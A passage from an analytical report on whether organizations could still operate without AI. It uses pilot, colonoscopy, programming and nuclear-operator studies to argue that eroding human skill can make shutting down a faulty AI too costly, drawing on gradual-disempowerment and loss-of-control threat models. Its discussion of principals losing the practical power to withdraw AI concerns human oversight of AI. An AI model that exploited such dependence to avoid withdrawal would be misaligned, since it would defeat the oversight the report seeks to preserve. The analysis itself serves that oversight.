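# Whether people could still run an organization without AI, and what that says about reclaiming control

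## Why the ability to work without AI bears on control

Companies, hospitals and public agencies are giving AI systems work that their own staff used to do. If this goes far enough, they become AI-run organizations, in which AI systems do most of the operating work and make most routine decisions. The principals, meaning the people entitled to direct the organization, such as owners, a board, ministers or commanders, keep the right to set its goals and the right to switch the AI off. But the right to switch it off is of little use if nobody can do the work afterwards. If human staff become less able to resume the work, this may therefore be a warning sign that the principals are losing control, even if their formal authority hasn't changed.

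Proposed legislation in the United States deals mainly with the ability to shut AI down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use those means. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers might also have to move services that depend on the affected AI to a backup system or an earlier version. That would reduce the disruption for users, but those moved to an earlier version would still depend on AI, and their staff might not be able to work without it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro, in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that workflows "could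 be disrupted overnight" if a model became unavailable.

Radiation oncology staff have described the same gap in their own work. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) follows the deployment of RadPlan, an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Planning became faster, more patients got treatment and the plans were slightly better. After six months, staff who had earlier spoken of rusty intuitions were noticing real declines in what they could do. One dosimetrist, a specialist who works out radiation doses, predicted that in a week-long RadPlan outage "the ground will give way before we remember how to stand on our own." The staff were judging their own skills, which is weaker evidence than a test. Still, although a clinic can switch off a planning tool in an afternoon, the dosimetrist worried that staff would struggle to work without it over the following week.

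### What counts as manual

Manual work means work that people do without AI, though they can still use ordinary software. A hospital that turns off its AI still has its patient database, spreadsheets and email, and staff who use them are working manually. A stricter standard would measure dependence on computers in general, which makes it hard for many organizations to go back to paper, rather than dependence on AI. The distinction is a little blurry in practice because vendors put AI features inside ordinary programs.

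An organization's manual capacity is how much of its essential work its people could do without AI, how well, and for how long. Duration matters as much as amount and quality. An insurer whose staff could handle every urgent claim for 72 hours without AI might be in serious trouble after a month, when staff can't keep working overtime and the less urgent claims have become urgent. Manual capacity matters most in a critical process, which is one whose interruption would soon cause serious harm or stop the organization.

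Manual reversion is the switch from automated to manual work, whether planned, drilled or forced. Reversibility is how far an organization could withdraw AI from its work at a cost its principals would accept. An organization can survive a forced reversion and still have poor reversibility if the reversion was so expensive that no board would choose it.

### When principals would withdraw the AI

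Suppose the principals learn that an AI system may have a dangerous fault. They can leave it running and accept the risk, or withdraw it and bear the disruption. If they simply weigh expected costs, they withdraw it when

p × L > C(m)

Here p is the probability that the AI, left in place, causes a particular harm during the period in question. L is the size of that harm, in money or some other common unit, so p × L is the expected harm. Manual capacity is m, and C(m) is the cost of withdrawing the AI given that capacity, including work left undone, mistakes, emergency hiring, and penalties for missed contracts. All else equal, C(m) rises as m falls.

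An imaginary payments company does essential work worth $1 million a day. Repairing its AI would take 40 days, during which the staff could do a share m of the work. Withdrawing the AI for that time would cost about $40 million × (1 − m). The principals believe there is a 2% chance that the fault will cause a loss of $500 million, so the expected harm is $10 million.

If the staff can do 90% of the work, withdrawing the AI costs $4 million and the principals should do it. Some years later, the company has let people go, the remaining staff are out of practice, and m has fallen to 30%. Withdrawal now costs $28 million. If the same fault occurred again, the same principals would leave the AI running, even though they would still have the same legal powers and a working off switch.

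Dividing both sides by L shows that they would act only if p, the probability of harm, exceeds C(m)/L. In the example that threshold rises from 0.8% to 5.6%, so harm must now be seven times as likely before the company pulls the system out. The decision flips when m passes 75%, though nothing visible happens that day. A formal power to stop can become unusable in this way without any rule changing.

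The inequality is crude, but refining it would not change the direction of the effect. It assumes that withdrawal prevents the harm, that the choice is all or nothing, and that each unit of lost work does the same damage. The third assumption is the weakest, because a payments company that processes half its transactions may lose far more than half its customers, and undone work in a critical process can injure people. Principals may also leave harm to outsiders out of L, which would make them even slower to act.

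Switching off the AI may not restore an organization's old capacity. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, uses the term "capability debris" for the human judgment and expertise that an organization loses by adopting AI and does not regain by removing it. There may be too few staff, their tacit knowledge (what people use in their work but have not written down) may be gone, and they may no longer trust their own decisions. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which eroded skill makes it harder to stop using AI the longer people have used it.

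The loss is also easy to miss. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms that reduce their human staff may keep output up while losing the capacity to recover, and that they often find out only when something breaks. The payments company would look healthy on ordinary performance figures throughout its decline from 90% to 30%.

Official definitions of "loss of control" only partly cover this situation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The payments company has lost none of those abilities. The International AI Safety Report instead describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and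 colleagues, 2025) compares such definitions and adds a middle category, "bounded" loss of control, for events that people could contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. It sets human disempowerment aside as too uncertain for its method, but the cost of containment it mentions under "bounded" loss of control is close to what C(m) tries to estimate before any event has happened.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

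People have worried for more than forty years that automation weakens the human backup. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

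Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. When the process responds oddly, this operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Operators also tend to be asked to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

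Without practice, people's knowledge of a process deteriorates along with their skill in handling it. They recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They don't retain what they learn from classroom teaching alone. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone who must step in at once can't do.

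Her remark about generations matters most for an organization that adopts AI today. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, and she reported concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. An early test of manual capacity could therefore look reassuring only because the people who used to do the job haven't retired yet.

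No person can check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster and on more information than a person can handle. This affects the other side of the inequality, because principals rely on someone to notice that p has gone up, and staff who no longer know the work are less likely to notice. Declining skill can raise the true cost of withdrawal while lowering the organization's estimate of the danger.

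Where shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge wrote, the system should shut itself down rather than rely on a person to take over. Her counterexample was an aircraft in flight, which somebody or something has to stabilize first. A hospital or a payments network is more like the aircraft. She wanted reliable automatic responses to failures too fast for any human to handle, and she recommended regular hands-on control or simulator practice to prepare operators for slower ones. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training. At one plant she knew of, operators on the night shift would switch the process to manual on their own initiative unless management was present.

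*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on other people's experiments, and it gives no figure for how quickly skills disappear. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply its reasoning to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who approve an agent's actions all day pay less attention to each one and get less practice at the underlying task. This is also a position paper, though it draws on newer studies of people working with AI.

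An AI-run organization may also no longer employ the people who used to do its purchasing, scheduling and correspondence, in which case refresher training would not help. Bainbridge's plants mostly did not have this problem, because their operators, though out of practice, still worked in the control room.

### Gradual disempowerment and its metrics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and also tend to answer to them less.

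If AI replaces human labour and thought in these systems, that second source of influence weakens, and the first may weaken with it. This can happen without any AI rebelling or even malfunctioning. Firms adopt AI because their competitors do, and governments because other governments do. Companies that no longer need workers can then use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, which makes it harder to use the state or the culture to protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. Their case rests on incentives and historical comparison, and the hardest step to establish is that people would lose their say once they are no longer needed.

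One of their mechanisms directly affects manual capacity. In what they call anticipatory disinvestment, people expect AI to take over a task, so firms stop training for it and individuals stop learning it before the AI can do it. Capacity could therefore start to fall while an organization still does most of its work by hand.

To find out how far the process has gone, Kulveit and colleagues call for measures of human influence in each domain:

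- For the economy, they propose AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the way wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.
- In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content people create, how common and how deep relationships between humans and AI become, and how well AI systems can sway people emotionally.
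- Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. They would also measure how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

They also want early warnings of feedback between the domains, and they leave open where the tipping points lie.

Researchers have begun to measure the potential for AI to disempower individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses a large number of real conversations with AI assistants and finds, among other things, that some users appear to follow AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. The potential for disempowerment grew over time in the user feedback data, but the study could not determine why. The study covers people's beliefs and choices, so it provides little evidence about whether a workplace could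 function without AI.

Most of the proposed metrics measure who decides or does things now. Manual capacity is what people could do if they had to, and those metrics may not reflect it. Suppose AI settles 80% of claims at each of two insurers. The first keeps enough trained adjusters to settle every urgent claim and has them work without AI one day a month. The second dismissed its adjusters three years ago. Both get the same score on the share of decisions made by AI, but only the first could withdraw the AI next week. A third insurer could score very well by having people sign off on every claim, even if none of them could assess a claim without the AI's summary.

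*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilizational risks, says permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost meaningful influence and also permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. An organization's ability to work without AI bears on the second condition, but only for that organization. Its chances of recovery also depend on other organizations. For example, an insurer that has lost its adjusters can hire some from a rival, unless all its rivals have lost theirs too.

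### The parts of manual capacity

A single figure for m, like the 30% in the payments example, combines several things that can fail separately. One is personal skill, which can fade without practice (skill decay). Skilled people may still fail as a crew if they have never practiced together under time pressure. There must also be enough of them to cover nights and keep working into a second week. And they need current records and procedures, as well as the tacit knowledge of colleagues who may have left.

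How much an organization needs the ability to work without AI depends on its integration depth: how many processes depend on AI, how tightly those processes are connected, and whether the work can still be done without AI. Excellent human schedulers are no use if the suppliers' systems accept orders only from another AI.

The time margin is the time available before harm divided by the time people need to take over. If a water utility has six hours before its tanks run low and its staff need two hours to take over, the margin is three. If they need twelve hours, the margin is one half, and the tanks run low before they can take over. The rebuild time is how long it would take to restore lost capacity by hiring, training and reconstructing procedures. A utility with a margin of one half and a rebuild time of two months can fix the problem fairly soon, though the work will be expensive. If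 the rebuild time is five years, its principals will have to keep relying on the AI in the meantime, whatever they come to think of it.

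## How fast people lose skills they no longer practise

Airline pilots provide some of the most detailed evidence on how individuals lose skills. They can switch off their automation one system at a time, and researchers can measure how well they then fly in a simulator. These studies involve ordinary autopilots and flight computers rather than AI, but the pilots are in much the same position as staff who supervise AI. They trained for work that a machine now mostly does, and their employers expect them to take over at short notice.

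### What pilots switch off

Each cockpit system covers a different part of flying, so switching it off tests a different skill:

- The autopilot moves the flight controls. When it is off, pilots steer by hand.
- The flight director calculates which control inputs the aircraft needs and displays them as cues. With the autopilot off and the flight director on, pilots only have to follow the cues. If they switch off the flight director as well, they have to scan the instruments and decide on each correction themselves, which pilots call flying on raw data.
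- The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust. Switching it off tests whether pilots can hold a speed while doing everything else.
- The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and feeds a map display. Without it, pilots tune in to radio beacons on the ground, read their charts, and keep track of where they are and what comes next.
- The alerting system monitors the aircraft's instruments and displays a warning when one fails. Without it, pilots have to notice that a reading looks wrong and check it against the others.

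An airline can run a "manual flying" exercise that tests very little, because pilots who hold the controls while following the flight director's cues are practicing steering but not the decisions behind it.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, removed these systems in turn. They tested 16 volunteers in a NASA simulator, all working Boeing 747-400 pilots (seven captains and nine first officers), who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew around Memphis, an airport new to most of them, with a copilot who did tasks on request but offered no advice.

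For the hand-flying part, the pilots followed a programmed route through an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. They flew the arrival with the autopilot on for comparison. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the needle showing distance from the course went all the way to one side. The table shows the share of assignments with an error.

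| Phase and type of error | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: left-right path to runway | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: descent path | not flown | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0% | 0% |
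| Missed approach: course | not flown | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0% | 6% |

Hand control and instrument scanning mostly held up, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The differences between conditions during arrival and approach were not statistically significant. The exception was speed control during the missed approach, the busiest phase of the flight. The paper's table lists the 38% figure for speed errors under raw-data flying, but according to its text, pilots made more of these errors with the flight director on.

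Navigation went much worse. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practiced it. They could work the equipment, and 15 tuned the beacon correctly. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot got through all three phases without a navigation error.

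The researchers then disabled the failure warnings and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, although a working one was available across the cockpit. Only nine diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When all the airspeed readings failed together, 15 pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 also came close enough to a stall to trigger the stall warning, and half the pilots triggered it at least four times. Pilots who had practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

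The pilots' attention may help explain the navigation errors. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer running, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also tended to make more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots can keep these skills by following the computer's work closely, and lose them if they program the route and then stop paying attention. This is only a reasonable guess, because the study had 16 pilots and their attention was not experimentally controlled.

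The study can't show how fast the skills declined, because nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and some may always have been weak navigators. It is better evidence of which skills are missing after years of supervising automation.

### Recent practice and total experience

A German experiment suggests that manual flying also suffers when practice gets rare enough. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from one European airline. The captains had flown about 15,000 hours on average and the first officers about 3,400, but the captains had made only 3.4 landings themselves in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

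Each pilot flew an approach to Munich in a session that simulated the end of a long night. After a missed approach the autopilot failed, and the pilot had to land by hand on raw data. Licensing rules allow a deviation of up to one dot on the cockpit scale to either side of the ideal path. Seven of the 27 captains and two of the 30 first officers exceeded that limit. The captains' average error was more than twice that of the first officers, both horizontally and vertically.

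The groups differed in more than practice. The captains were 20 years older on average, had left flight school 20 years before the first officers, and flew the Airbus A340, which weighs more than four times as much as the first officers' A320. Their recent simulator training had also focused more on command decisions, while the first officers had been practicing hand flying. Haslbeck and colleagues deliberately chose two extreme groups, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from practice alone. They cite Ebbatson (2009), who found that hand flying in the preceding weeks predicted performance better than total career hours.

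Casner and colleagues reported more reassuring results on hand control, perhaps partly because of how they tested it. They counted a course error only when the needle reached full deflection, while the German study used a tighter limit. Their pilots were also volunteers, and Haslbeck and colleagues warn that pilots who volunteer for such experiments tend to be more skilled. In the German study, the airline scheduled randomly chosen pilots, although two volunteers replaced captains who had called in sick.

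### What regulators ask for

Regulators have encouraged hand flying for more than a decade but have required much less of it. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) compares the main rules. In 2013 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended manual flying exercises in every pilot's recurrent training and encouraged pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights where conditions allowed. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave similar advice that year, and in 2017 it recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as they safely could.

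The main binding requirements for pilots are a proficiency check about once a year and, since 2019, training in recovering an aircraft from an unusual attitude or a stall. According to Leonidov, no rule requires pilots to fly by hand regularly between yearly checks. The check usually includes only a short stretch of hand flying within a longer scenario, and examiners don't consistently score it separately from how well the pilot manages the automation. The airline and the regulator therefore learn little from a pass about whether manual skill is rising or falling.

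Leonidov reviewed accident and incident reports collected by safety authorities and the industry from 2010 to 2024, and counted 73 cases in which crews lost control of an airliner in flight. In 41 of them, the reports cited weak manual flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. That category is too broad to measure skill decay, because a pilot who reacts late may never have flown any better. Leonidov also acknowledges that the effect of fading skill is hard to separate from other factors in an accident.

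Two well-known crashes show how hard it can be to tell whether lost flying skills caused an accident. Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. French investigators found that the crew made inappropriate control inputs and didn't recognize the stall that followed. The copilots had never trained in hand flying at high altitude, so the crew may never have had the skill. Asiana 214 struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco in 2013. American investigators found that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, and failed to monitor their airspeed. Haslbeck and colleagues cite both accidents as signs of poor manual flying, but the findings concern monitoring and understanding the aircraft at least as much as steering it, which fits what Casner and colleagues saw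 in the simulator.

### What makes a skill last

How well people retain a skill depends on how long they go without using it, what kind of skill it is, and how well they first learned it. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer studied all three in 1971, in an experiment that Casner and colleagues use as their starting point. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan instruments and work the controls if they had learned these skills well. Their ability to recall procedures, picture the aircraft's position, calculate in their heads and recognize abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. These cognitive skills needed frequent practice, however well the pilots had learned them.

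According to Casner and colleagues, the rules on recent flying experience reflect that difference. A private pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which is more mentally demanding.

Whether a skill is manual or mental only roughly predicts how fast it fades. In 2011, Boet and colleagues reported in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. A short, fixed procedure may be easier to retain than the judgment needed to track a changing situation, even though both are largely mental.

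These studies don't support a standard monthly rate of decline. Leonidov bases recommended training intervals partly on a 30% decline in cognitive flying skills over four months and attributes the figure to Casner and colleagues, but their paper contains no such measurement. The four months come from the 1971 experiment, whose pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas today's airline pilots watch their aircraft navigate all day. Watching gives them some practice, though how much probably depends on how closely they watch.

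Hand-eye skills hold up well without practice, but that is little help to most organizations that adopt AI. A claims adjuster will remember how to enter a payment but may lose the ability to notice that an invoice doesn't match the damage, or to keep 60 open cases in order without a machine ranking them. Those tasks are much more like navigating without the computer than like steering.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

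The best-known evidence on AI itself comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then had it on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

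Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI system arrived and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, puts the relative fall at about 21%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Even with AI switched on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the earlier 28.4% without AI.

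This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have affected the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study has no record of how long doctors spent looking. The detection rate also fell most at the two centers where it had been highest, which could happen if their rates in the first period were high partly by chance.

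Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. They acknowledge the other problems and call for randomized trials. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

If the effect is real, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still did almost half of the later procedures without AI, and three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and less motivated when it is off. That would be a change of habit rather than a loss of skill, and it might reverse within weeks.

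A newer Norwegian trial gives some support to that reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

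The trial found no significant change, but there may still have been one. For the experienced doctors, a rough 95% interval on the raw figures runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about three, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely but a smaller one is possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase, so their results are very weak evidence. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, which are easier to miss.

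The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI on other days, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear some time after the AI is removed. An organization forced to turn off its AI would first resemble the Polish case, with staff who had been relying on AI the day before, and later the Norwegian one.

Longer observation hasn't settled the question. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues (2026) followed a hospital for three years and found that doctors did not get worse at finding adenomas without AI after the hospital introduced an AI system. Those who were already good at it improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and this could hide a loss of skill.

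### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

All of these doctors and pilots could once do the work unaided, but people who start their careers with AI may never reach that point. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practicing and gets worse, from "never-skilling", in which a novice never becomes good. For manual capacity, the main difference is that an expert who is out of practice may need a refresher course, while a novice needs the whole training, which makes the rebuild time much longer.

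The evidence on learning is stronger than the evidence on forgetting because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

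The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers without AI had to fix more errors during the task. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how programmers used the assistant. Those who had it write or repair their code averaged under 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about code it had written, averaged 65% or more. But these groups had between two and seven members, and the programmers had chosen their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning.

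The experiment shows that AI can reduce what people learn from a task. It tested one library on one day, so it can't show whether they would catch up over months of work. The subtitle of the Next Web article, which says that juniors using AI "never learn to debug", therefore goes further than the results. Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

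Newer trials have found mixed effects of AI help on people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several. In one, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 people an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher and kept most of that advantage a week later. Another set of trials from 2026, with 1,222 participants in all, found that AI help improved performance at the time but left people about 0.42 standard deviations worse once they had to work alone. In an earlier trial with 117 people, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that AI help improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned.

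Across these trials, people who used AI for explanations or hints tended to do better afterwards than people who asked for finished work. If the way they used AI caused the difference, an employer could protect learning by changing how new staff use it. But participants in the trials with this pattern chose how to use AI, so researchers would need to assign people at random to a way of using it to find out.

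Shen and Tamkin also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compare AI to an exoskeleton because consultants without technical training could do data science with it but not after they lost access. A manager looking at the work they did with AI would have concluded that they could do data science.

### What a skill test must contain

A useful test has to include the skills that fade first. An insurance adjuster, for example, could be given a stack of claims without AI summaries and no warning that one contains a forged invoice and another is missing a police report. The adjuster would have to decide which claims were urgent as well as settle them. The faults should change from one test to the next. Otherwise staff will learn to spot the forged invoice, much as pilots may learn to handle only the few failures their airline rehearses.

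The AI also has to be off, which is hard to ensure. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another platform where they could watch screen recordings. Employees who fear for their jobs would have even more reason to cheat, so an employer should probably make clear that a poor score leads to training rather than dismissal.

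The employer should choose the people at random and put the test on their work schedule, rather than rely on asking staff how well they would cope. In a study by Gillen (2008), cited by Haslbeck and colleagues, pilots rated their own hand flying higher than their simulator results justified.

To show whether people's skills have changed, the test needs a baseline from before the AI arrived and equally difficult cases each time. Simulated cases are better for this than results from real work, where the cases can change, as they may have done in Poland. Testing people on their first day without AI and again a few weeks later would also help distinguish a lapse of attention, which may pass in that time, from a lost skill, which will not.

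Scores for people who did the work before AI should be reported separately from scores for those who joined later. Suppose an insurer has 20 adjusters. Fifteen are veterans with a 90% chance of passing a test without AI, and five are newcomers with a 40% chance, so the expected pass rate is 77.5%. If ten veterans retire over the next few years and similar newcomers replace them, the expected rate falls to 52.5%. Nobody has forgotten anything, so a refresher course for the remaining veterans wouldn't reverse the drop.

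Pass rates in small teams also vary by chance. If each of 20 people has a steady 90% chance of passing, about 18 should pass, but 16 or fewer will pass about 13% of the time. A manager who saw 18 passes one year and 16 the next would have little reason to think skill had declined. Graded scores help because they also show changes among people who pass. In the German simulator study, only nine pilots failed, but the difference between the groups was clear from how far all 57 strayed from the ideal path.

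## How nuclear plants test crews against pass marks and time limits

American nuclear plants test every licensed operator every year, whereas the studies of pilots and doctors each tested a group once or over a limited period. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects the failure rates and grades them. It also decides when a plant may rely on people acting by hand in place of a physical safeguard. Operators keep their ordinary computers and automation during the tests, so a pass shows only that a crew could take over when some of the machines fail.

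### The two-year cycle

The federal requalification rule, reproduced on FindLaw, requires each plant to run a training program of no more than two years and to start the next one promptly when it ends. It covers reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior operators, who direct them. Both must pass an operating test every year and a written exam once per program.

The rule also lists 27 control tasks and faults for operators to practice. They must go through 12 of them every year, where they apply to the plant's design, including starting up the reactor, controlling the feedwater by hand and coping with a loss of electrical power. They must go through the other 15 every two years, including the failure of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant itself. The NRC may also approve a plant's own program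 in place of the list, based on a systematic approach to training. Airline pilots have no comparable duty to fly by hand between their yearly checks.

The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), an inspection procedure that took effect in January 2025, details the operating test. Each operator does at least five short tasks alone, some in the control room or simulator and some in the plant. In at least 40% of the tasks, the usual method doesn't work and the operator has to find another.

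Each operator also joins a crew for at least two simulator scenarios. Each scenario includes at least five malfunctions, one of which comes after the crew has turned to its emergency procedures. It also includes at least two critical tasks, which are actions the crew must get right to keep the plant safe, such as manually starting a cooling pump that failed to start automatically. Inspectors watch how well the supervisor directs the crew and whether crew members communicate clearly, deal with the most important alarms first and follow the right procedure.

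Plants test different crews in different weeks, so crews tested early could tell later ones what was on the test. To limit this, plants must repeat fewer than half of the tasks and scenario events from earlier weeks of the same cycle in any one week's test. Plants also separate or monitor people who have finished part of the test so that they can't describe it to those who haven't.

When an operator or crew fails, the plant typically takes them off shift, retrains them and tests them again. The NRC can demand evidence of the extra training before they return to duty. The second test can't reuse any item unchanged, and each event in a repeated scenario must change enough to require a different response from the crew. In a 2005 explanation of the grading system, the NRC described the danger as inadequately trained operators going back on shift.

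NRC inspectors watch at least four control-room activities and four training or testing sessions at a typical site each year. Every two years, a team of at least two spends about a week on site checking the tests, the simulator and the operators' records. In total, the NRC budgets about 82 hours of inspectors' time per site per year for this work. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant's exams, it can give its own.

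### How failures become findings

After each round of tests, an inspector works out two rates:

individual failure rate = operators who failed any part ÷ operators tested

crew failure rate = crews that failed the simulator scenarios ÷ crews tested

Operators who fail, retrain and then pass still count as failures. A failure rate based on final results would probably stay near zero, because people retrain until they pass. Inspectors also compare the number of people tested with the number licensed and ask about anyone missing, which makes it harder for a plant to leave out its weakest operators.

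If either rate exceeds 20%, the plant has a performance deficiency, though it usually hasn't broken any rule. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2019), Appendix I of the agency's Inspection Manual Chapter 0609, then places the finding on the agency's color scale, which runs from Green, the least serious, through White and Yellow to Red. The finding is White if either rate is above 40% and Green otherwise. A rate of 50% or more can also lead to a broader inspection of the plant's training.

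The NRC used the 20% and 40% thresholds from at least 2011 to 2025, but they may have changed since. The NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-016* (2026) introduced a new edition of Appendix I on April 30, and two weeks later its *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) revised the criteria for moving a plant into closer oversight.

Most plants have few crews, so one failure can make a large difference. The table applies the 2025 thresholds to plants with four, five and six crews.

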